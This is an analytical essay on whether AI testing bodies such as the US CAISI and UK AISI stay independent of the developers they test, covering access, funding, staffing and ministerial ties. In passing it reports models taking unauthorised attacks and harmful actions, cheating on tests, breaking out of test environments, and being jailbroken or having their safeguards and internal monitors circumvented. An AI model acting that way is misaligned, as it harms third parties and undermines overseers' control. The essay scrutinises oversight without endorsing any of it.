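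NIST's mission of promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through better measurement long predates the Trump administration. But Lutnick made the priority more explicit when he took "Safety" out of the centre's name in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The Commerce Department put "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its announcement, and it used the phrase "American AI dominance" again when it approved chip exports to the Gulf. When the centre changed its name a second time, the department explained on its *Super Intelligence* page that the new term reflected the technology's "limitless promise". These phrases don't alter test results, but the centre's staff can tell from them which results their superiors will welcome.

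The instruction to publish on Chinese models probably matters more than the slogans. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all measure a Chinese model against American ones. Those five are a small part of the more than 40 evaluations it has completed. Even if every published number were right, the public would get a lopsided picture, because it would read in detail about the weaknesses of Chinese models and very little about those of American ones.

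Access explains part of this, as it does for UK AISI's choice of models. But CAISI already runs commercially available American models for its comparisons, and it could publish a full assessment of one. UK AISI depends on the same companies for access and has still published damaging findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

The imbalance became more striking in the summer of 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. Yet CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 test followed six days later. Either the pause was short or it did not apply to Chinese models.

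The order, signed on 2 June, moved some testing out of public view. According to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator, it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing. He argued in part that CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models had helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms", which is much the same effect that Hartford condemns.

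### When the same department shut down an American model

CAISI's parent department, Commerce, has done more commercial damage to an American developer than any CAISI report is known to have done to a Chinese one. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the order had explicitly barred mandatory licensing and that critics thought the new controls amounted to licensing.

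The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the government acted after reports that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the department restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

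This is hard to square with the idea that the American government simply protects its own companies. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, and Americans could still download it. Anthropic's two newest models were shut down for more than two weeks over what the company called a narrow potential jailbreak. The difference had practical reasons, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and Fable 5 was far more capable. But the shutdown also risked hurting American AI sales in general. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser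 to the administration, who found the move "baffling" when the same government was loosening controls on chip exports to China.

The episode is weak evidence about CAISI's own conduct, because the reported trigger was Amazon's finding, not a CAISI test. But it is some evidence against the idea that the centre's superiors want it to favour Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds to that evidence. It says that CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days in an earlier incident. An administration that wants American AI to dominate can still punish an American company that defies it.

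American developers now have a strong reason to cooperate with government testing, whatever they think of the testers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June controls turned the administration's secretive testing framework into a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The administration has not published the framework, so competitors and customers cannot check whether it applies the same terms to every American developer.

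## Can an institute criticise companies that can refuse it access?

UK AISI published harsh findings about Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 while it needed access to both companies' next models, so dependence on access doesn't stop an institute from criticising developers. It may still soften the criticism, but that is much harder to check because the institute publishes only part of what it finds.

### How the need for access could soften a report

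An institute that studies frontier models needs access to new ones, because results for last year's models soon stop mattering. The developer decides who gets a model before release. A harsh report can damage the developer's reputation or sales, so the developer may exclude the institute next time. Even if nobody makes a threat, the institute's staff can foresee this and may tone down, delay or withhold a finding.

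A little algebra helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that the institute values publishing a harsh finding at *B* and getting the next model at *A*, and that publishing raises the chance of a refusal by *p*. Publishing is then worthwhile only if

*B* > *p* × *A*

For UK AISI, *A* is clearly large, because early testing sets it apart from most others who study these models. The dispute is about *p*. If developers tolerate criticism, *p* is close to zero and the institute risks almost nothing by being frank. If they retaliate, even an important finding may not seem worth losing access over.

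This pressure affects what the institute publishes much more than what it tells a company in private. Developers want blunt private reports because they can use them. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. The AI Security Institute says this work is meant to inform governments and help developers secure their systems. It could do both quite well and still leave the public with too favourable an impression.

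If the argument is right, one would expect the institute's public criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to be rare, vague or confined to matters that people already know about. One would also expect the institute to be blunter about developers that cannot refuse it access, and companies to tend to refuse access after harsh reports.

### Why a developer might tolerate criticism

A developer's own assurance that its model is safe persuades few people. As Rishi Sunak told The New York Times, companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A tester that only praised developers would soon be unconvincing too, so developers have some interest in a tester that sometimes criticises them.

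Companies also benefit from the institute's testing, and would lose that help if they shut it out. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic previously gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and changed its defences in response to what they found.

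Companies also look bad when they refuse outsiders. In late 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with some passages blacked out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked for the full text. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing material could help competitors. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title, that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety", and asked for a copy in confidence.

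Damage to its reputation deters a company from refusing access only if people find out about the refusal. The British government makes that less likely by declining to comment on access. The best-known refusal became public because officials talked to the Financial Times.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. In April the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview.

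Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but it will do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. UK AISI therefore did not have the version most useful for measuring dangerous abilities when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute had exposed that problem in Mythos 5 but could not check the improvement before release.

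*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was working with the US government to widen access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, quotes a British government source who said that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request, but they had no confirmation. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

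Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave his explanation in a letter to Byrne that month. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that marked jumps in capability across the industry.

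If De Zoete's explanation is right, Anthropic did not single out the institute. But it doesn't show whether Anthropic or the American government had limited the model to American organisations. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic withheld the model without giving an explanation. The letter's mild tone would fit a director who feared losing access to more models, but most civil servants write to parliamentary committees in that tone.

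On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior American official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations arguing that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety.

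If the policy covered every model, it still had not stopped UK AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the June executive order had already provided for the US government to see certain models before any other "trusted partner".

The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him crediting talks with the US government and the companies, some held at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. He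 did not list every model, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. He also did not promise that the arrangement would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

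*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption may have lasted longer. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. If so, the restriction was in force by 1 September and lasted about 40 days.

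### Did the August report cost the institute its access?

Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of UK AISI's report on Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. The refusal came four weeks after that report, but the timing is weak evidence of a link because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any critical report will come out within weeks of a launch.

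American restrictions are the better-supported explanation. They would account for the exclusion of everyone outside the United States, and they fit both the White House's stated policy and LBC's account. But they do not fully explain Anthropic's refusal. Ticong observes that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI tested it. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra within days of Anthropic's refusal. Washington may have tightened its policy over the summer, or Anthropic may have been more cautious than OpenAI after the export controls of June. Neither company has said whether either explanation is right.

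The incident could also have affected access even if Anthropic had no wish to punish the institute. Anthropic responded to it by pausing some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightening containment. After its model attacked strangers during a test, the company might well have hesitated to supply a stronger one for similar tests. But no report links the pause to the decision on Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic seems not to have broken with the institute. In September it was still reviewing the institute's transcripts of the incident, and in October it published its own analysis on the same day as the institute's highly critical follow-up. It also remained open to other outside scrutiny. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September the company promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity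 incidents at OpenAI. This makes retaliation over a single model less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Criticism published while access was at stake

A better way to estimate *p* is to look at what each company did after the institute criticised it:

| UK AISI's criticism in 2026 | Developer | Next known decision on access |
|---|---|---|
| April: sabotage tests of Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Gave the institute Fable 5 before release |
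| July and August: cheating study and incident report | OpenAI | Gave it GPT-6 Astra before release |
| July and August: cheating study and incident report | Anthropic | Withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| September: GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks | OpenAI | Gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release |
| October: follow-up on Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Not known |

Developers granted access in three of the four cases with a known outcome, and the one refusal has another plausible cause. This suggests that *p* is fairly low, at least for OpenAI. Four cases can't show that it is zero, and the August report was far more favourable to OpenAI than to Anthropic, so it was a weaker test of how OpenAI responds to criticism.

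The September finding is the best evidence that UK AISI will criticise a company it relies on for access. The institute published it on 28 September, four days after the news that the White House wanted OpenAI to hold models back. It named the model and contradicted what OpenAI had claimed at launch, though nothing forced it to run the test or publish the result. The August and October reports are weaker evidence because the attack they describe was already public.

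Some of the AI Security Institute's criticism poses little risk to its access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. This finding gives no developer an advantage over another, so no developer has much reason to resent it. The summary also reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. This result is more pointed, and customers would want to know which models these were, but the summary does not name them.

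All of this evidence comes from what the institute chose to publish. It has tested many more models than it has named, and The New York Times reports that it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Between April and October 2026 it published five critical pieces about Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, but the public would have seen the same five whether its staff had written six or fifty. The published record can therefore refute the claim that the institute never criticises the companies it depends on, but it can't show how much criticism the institute withholds.

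An institute can also have good reasons to withhold a finding. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers until the developer fixed the safeguard. When New York Times reporters watched the institute's staff get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. An outsider who knew only that the institute had withheld a finding would not know whether it was protecting the public or the company.

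### Models that need no permission

Open-weight models offer a rough comparison, because their developers cannot stop the institute from testing them after release. If fear of being refused access affected what the institute published, it should be harsher about these models than about closed ones. So far it has been harsher about closed models. Its most damaging findings concern Anthropic and OpenAI, while its July comparison of Chinese open-weight models with closed ones began with the benefits of open weights.

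The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese models were months behind on hacking and so gave less cause for alarm. The institute also tested them mainly for skill, while it examined the American models for misconduct as well. A fairer check would give both groups the same misconduct test and compare the wording of the results.

The institute can at least publish awkward findings about open-weight models without worrying about losing access to the next one. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on making open-weight biological models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. It found the method effective, but warned that the protection might not survive further training. This is a serious limitation, because anyone with a model's files can train it further.

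Testing only open-weight models would not free an institute from depending on developers. It would be studying hacking abilities that the leading closed models had reached months earlier. It would also usually have to wait for a model's release, because finding flaws before then still requires the developer's cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, warns that open-weight models are difficult to control once released. The developer of a closed model can refuse the test, but it can also fix the flaws that testers find, even after launch.

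### Does dependence compromise evaluators in general?

Some campaigners for binding rules think that an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work is subordinate to that company, whatever its staff intend, and does harm even if its reports are frank. They argue that its presence makes a weak system look adequate, because the public believes someone is checking while the company remains free to ignore the findings. They also say it shifts the burden of proof, because development continues until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Finally, they think it draws talented people away from the effort to change the law.

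Defenders of evaluators reply that critics should point to specific decisions an evaluator got wrong, rather than infer misconduct from its position. UK AISI does fairly well by that standard, though outsiders cannot see its decisions not to publish.

They also argue that legislators find it hard to regulate something that nobody knows how to measure. On this account, voluntary testing makes later legislation easier by producing methods and trained staff that a regulator could use. British politics in 2026 supports them more than the critics. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that Byrne's committee called for legislation in November. The committee cited AI agents that had broken out of test environments, and UK AISI had documented such behaviour in August. It also praised the institute's work as "invaluable", but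 still did not think that voluntary tests were enough.

The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer, but it is mostly a complaint about the law. UK AISI does not certify models as safe, and closing it would not oblige companies to prove their models are safe. Without it, the public would have only the developers' own assessments and whatever outsiders could learn after launch. But the critics are right that a careless reader may take "tested by the government" to mean "approved by the government".

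The events of autumn 2026 exposed a different weakness in the original argument, which depends on the developer deciding who gets the next model. For some weeks, the White House apparently had a large say in that decision. When another government can block access, the institute gains less by being gentle with Anthropic. But it then has a reason to avoid offending Washington, which could affect what it publishes about American policy or about how American models compare with Chinese ones. There is no evidence that it has held back on either subject, and it published its critical follow-up on Mythos 5 less than two weeks after regaining access.

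Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted and should build up other work. They suggest helping British testing companies become trusted providers, and researching ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. This work would lower *A*, the next model's value to the institute. Being refused access would then matter less to the institute, so it would have less reason to soften a report. It would still need early access to find flaws before the public encounters them.

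## What ties of money, staff and policy link the UK institute to developers?

UK AISI's core budget is public money, but it also runs a research fund that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for. It recruits from the companies it tests, and the ministers responsible for it want AI companies to invest in Britain. Developers therefore have several possible ways to influence the institute. There is little evidence so far that they have used any of them to change a finding.

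### Company money

The Alignment Project is a fund that pays outside researchers to work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the institute, reports that the fund had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the £12 million added that month. The project's website also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers, alongside charities, investors and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The announcement gives a figure only for OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much of the fund comes from companies in total.

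OpenAI's donation pays for research grants, not for testing. If OpenAI pulled out, some researchers would lose their funding, but the institute could go on testing OpenAI's models with the £66 million a year it gets from the government. The donation therefore gives OpenAI less influence over the institute than its control of access does. It may still give OpenAI some influence, because the institute would not want to lose a fifth of the funding for a project that the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, calls its flagship.

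A more plausible worry is that companies could steer the grants. A developer would presumably prefer research that its engineers can use to research suggesting that its whole approach is unsafe. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a "moderation board" judged the full proposals, but the institute's announcement doesn't make clear whether funders sit on that board. The government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gives a typical range of £50,000 to £1 million per project and adds that the coalition's partners may consider funding larger ones. Companies may therefore have a direct say over the biggest grants.

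OpenAI describes its $7.5 million contribution to the project as support for independent research outside the leading laboratories. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer the money. This puts some distance between OpenAI and the researchers, though Renaissance Philanthropy also backs the project.

Seven expert advisers guide the project's direction. The website lists one of them, Sydney Levine, as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, noting that the appointment is still to be confirmed. It lists another, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The most concrete potential conflict involves a third adviser, Yoshua Bengio, because LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, won one of the first 60 grants. LawZero is an obvious candidate for such a fund, and the advisers' published role is to guide research priorities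 rather than choose grant recipients. Still, the institute could easily have stated in its announcement whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

If donations bought leniency, companies that gave money should fare better in the institute's publications than companies that did not. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave money, and the institute's most damaging findings are about their models. Google is not on the list of backers, and the institute has not published a test that names a Google model. Three companies are too few to prove much, and access also affects the comparison. But the institute published its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks seven months after OpenAI's pledge, which suggests that the pledge did not buy silence.

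### Research with developers

The institute also does research jointly with developers. In December 2025 it expanded an existing collaboration with Google DeepMind through a memorandum on research. UK AISI's blog index lists an agreement in February 2026 with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, to study the security and social effects of voice AI. The agreement with Microsoft in May covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects.

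In October 2025 the institute published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the text a model learns from, and found that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

This did little to promote Anthropic, which trains its own models on large amounts of text. But any developer could have the same weakness, so admitting it would not send Anthropic's customers to a rival. Joint papers are probably more often about such shared weaknesses, because a company has much less reason to help write a paper on why its model misbehaves more than its competitors' models do. Even if nobody suppresses anything, the institute's researchers may spend time on shared weaknesses that they could have spent on problems specific to one company.

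Some of the collaboration goes well beyond testing products. In July 2026 the institute described its attacks on frontier AI companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch AI agents that misbehave inside the company. Without such access, outsiders would learn almost nothing about these monitors. But it probably also means that the institute's staff know more and more that they are not free to publish.

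The terms on publication matter more than the research topics. A company might have the right to check a draft for trade secrets, to delay it while fixing a flaw, or to veto it. Checks and delays are ordinary in security research and acceptable to readers. A veto would be far worse, because readers wouldn't know that anything had been withheld. When Anthropic had passages blacked out of METR's report on its research, readers could see that something was missing. The institute's index lists what the partners plan to study, but not which of these rights they have. The institute could show this by publishing the relevant clauses, which are unlikely to contain anything secret.

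### Staff from developers

The institute's technical staff come from AI safety organisations, universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. Many took a pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer until September 2026, had worked at OpenAI. The institute would struggle to do its job without such staff, because few other people know how to test a frontier model thoroughly. The columnist wrote that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest. That is true of the institute as an organisation, but its employees may still own shares in developers, feel loyal to them or hope to work for them.

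An employee who kept shares in Anthropic would gain if the company did well. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Selling ends the financial interest, but it is harder to require every recruit to sell, because private companies often restrict when employees can do so. A recruit who cannot sell should not test that company's models. British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their work, but the institute doesn't appear to publish which of its staff hold shares in developers or which tests they stay out of.

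Institute staff who used to work for a developer could remain loyal to it, but those who left for lower pay may be unusually critical of it. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Coxon did not join the institute, but the Mint column says staff there privately share such worries about new models, and many want more government intervention.

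Future jobs are probably a bigger problem than past ones, since developers pay more. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to embarrass it. But testers may have an incentive to find as many flaws as possible, because a developer's security team would hire them for that skill. The New York Times describes one tester, Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards and took the job instead of one at a San Francisco technology company. Managers, who decide whether to publish a flaw and how to word it, have more temptation to be gentle. The civil service can delay or restrict the jobs officials take when they leave, but this would not stop a manager from being tactful in the meantime.

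Staff are also bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. These protect companies' secrets and keep dangerous methods private, but they would also make it hard for staff to tell the public if a manager had softened their report. The absence of complaints from staff is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

### Two moves to Anthropic

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic shows how British safeguards can work in practice, although it involved a related public body rather than the institute itself. Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's plan for the industry. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money and is one of the Alignment Project's backers. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its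 dealings with governments outside North America, and he planned to keep the ARIA post.

Officials had already approved this. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that they learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Under these, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

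Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He agreed to stay until 6 November under tighter rules. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

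Neither Onwurah nor McDonald suggested that Clifford had steered anything towards Anthropic. But officials had judged the conflict manageable, and the arrangement ended less than a week after the public learned of it. Officials evidently had a looser standard for acceptable conflicts than Parliament did. If the same is true at the institute, a published account of how it manages conflicts would be much more useful than an assurance that it manages them properly.

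Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic is probably less troubling, though it looks worse at first. He founded the institute as prime minister and later became a senior adviser to the company. The official advice on that appointment, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, found that his dealings with Anthropic in office had been limited to one roundtable and perhaps some large events. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job. It is also hard to see how founding the institute favoured Anthropic over OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

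Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, has a background in government. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, led the setting up of the institute, and had earlier been a special adviser in the education department. Someone with this career seems more likely to be sensitive to what ministers want than to favour a developer out of loyalty.

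### Ministers who want AI investment

Until July 2026 UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also trying to attract AI companies to Britain. The department signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic memorandum was about "AI opportunities". The July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which was not legally binding, covered investment in infrastructure, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the institute.

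A company that dislikes a report could put pressure on the institute indirectly. It could complain to a minister who is hoping for a new data centre, and the minister could ask the institute whether the report can be delayed. In research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 84% of respondents had a similar fear about government and large technology companies.

Andy Burnham broke up the department when he became prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". Support for new industries went to a different department, so the institute is now a little further from the people who try to attract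 investors. But it is closer to the people who want civil servants to use AI, and a harsh finding about a model that the civil service had just adopted would embarrass the institute's own department.

The separation is also incomplete. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office shares control of a £500 million fund for investing in British AI firms such as Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and has the same parent company. Isomorphic designs drugs, so the institute wouldn't normally test its models, but the link gives the government another reason to care how Google's AI businesses do. A minister said in a June 2026 Lords debate that a further £1.1 billion would go into AI hardware.

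The same people often handle both safety and growth. Kanishka Narayan is minister for AI in both departments. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer and also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and her advice covered economic growth. She stepped back from both jobs in September. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and advises the AI Taskforce on security.

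Such overlaps can help, because a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister can get a warning heard quickly. But they also leave the institute with little formal protection if ministers want it to be quiet. Its publications since it moved to the Cabinet Office don't suggest that ministers have asked it to be, as they include critical reports from August, September and October 2026. The department's own press statements have been gentler. When asked in September about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model, a spokesperson told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

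### The directors' letter

Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors, is dated the next day. On the Monday, Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs, and the institute published it at his request, according to 10 Downing Street.

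The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as writing that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors thought that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that, on the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was at first doubling every eight months, was doubling in under five months by February 2026, and has grown faster still since.

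The directors wrote to the head of government that nobody, including the developers, had shown that existing safety methods would keep working. An institute that existed to reassure the public on developers' behalf would not have written this. Burnham then called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks and for developers to report incidents quickly, both of which would place a burden on developers.

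But the letter is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. The passages that Burnham and the press quoted do not single out any company, so the directors risked little of their access to developers. Leading developers were also giving similar warnings. Burnham based his remarks on conversations with the institute and the heads of the laboratories it tests, so the public heard the same message from both. Someone who thinks warnings about dangerous AI are marketing could see the letter as the most official example so far.

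Critics would accuse the institute of protecting developers if it played down the risks, and they can accuse it of advertising for developers if it stresses them, so no warning could settle this suspicion. It is better to ask whether the claims are true. The institute has published the measurements behind the claim about hacking tasks. The claim about self-improvement is a forecast, and the directors admitted their uncertainty.

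The letter also served interests unrelated to developers. Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI, and a warning from his own experts helped him make the case for it. He also gave the institute a larger role in international standards. The directors may have been sincere, but the letter is stronger evidence of the institute's independence from companies than of its independence from the prime minister.

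### Opportunity and actual capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits with formalising the theory, thought that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In frontier AI, technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that these conditions increase the danger of capture.

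The theory of regulatory capture doesn't fit UK AISI neatly, however. The institute enforces no rules and issues no licences, so developers would have to influence its research priorities, published findings or advice to ministers instead. Its tests also make ministers less reliant on companies for information about frontier models, and that reliance is one of the conditions that make capture likely. Cutting the institute's ties with developers completely could therefore make the government easier to capture.

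*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 policy experts about how the industry gains influence over AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, thirteen advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of information. In the UK, the Alignment Project resembles academic capture, because companies help to pay researchers who might otherwise criticise them. The research agreements and confidential access create openings for managing information, and ministers' meetings with company heads allow both advocacy and agenda-setting.

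But these are resemblances, and each could exist without anyone's judgement having changed. Evidence of actual capture would have to show the institute making a different decision because of the tie:

| Tie | How it could lead to capture | What would show that it had |
|---|---|---|
| Company money for grants | Funders steer research towards questions that suit them | The institute overruled its reviewers after a funder objected |
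| Joint research | A partner blocks an unwelcome result | A draft lost a finding at the partner's request, with no secret or security flaw at stake |
| Staff | Employees go easy on a past or future employer | Former employees of a developer judged its models more kindly than colleagues who read the same transcripts |
| Ministers' wish for investment | Ministers ask for silence | The institute held a finished report until a company had signed a deal |
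| Standards written with industry | Developers get rules that they already meet | The institute adopted a company's wording against the advice of outside experts |

Most of this evidence would be in emails, drafts and minutes that outsiders cannot see, but the institute could compare staff judgements in an ordinary experiment. It would give the same transcripts, with the developers' names removed where possible, to staff who have worked at each company and staff who have not, and compare their ratings.

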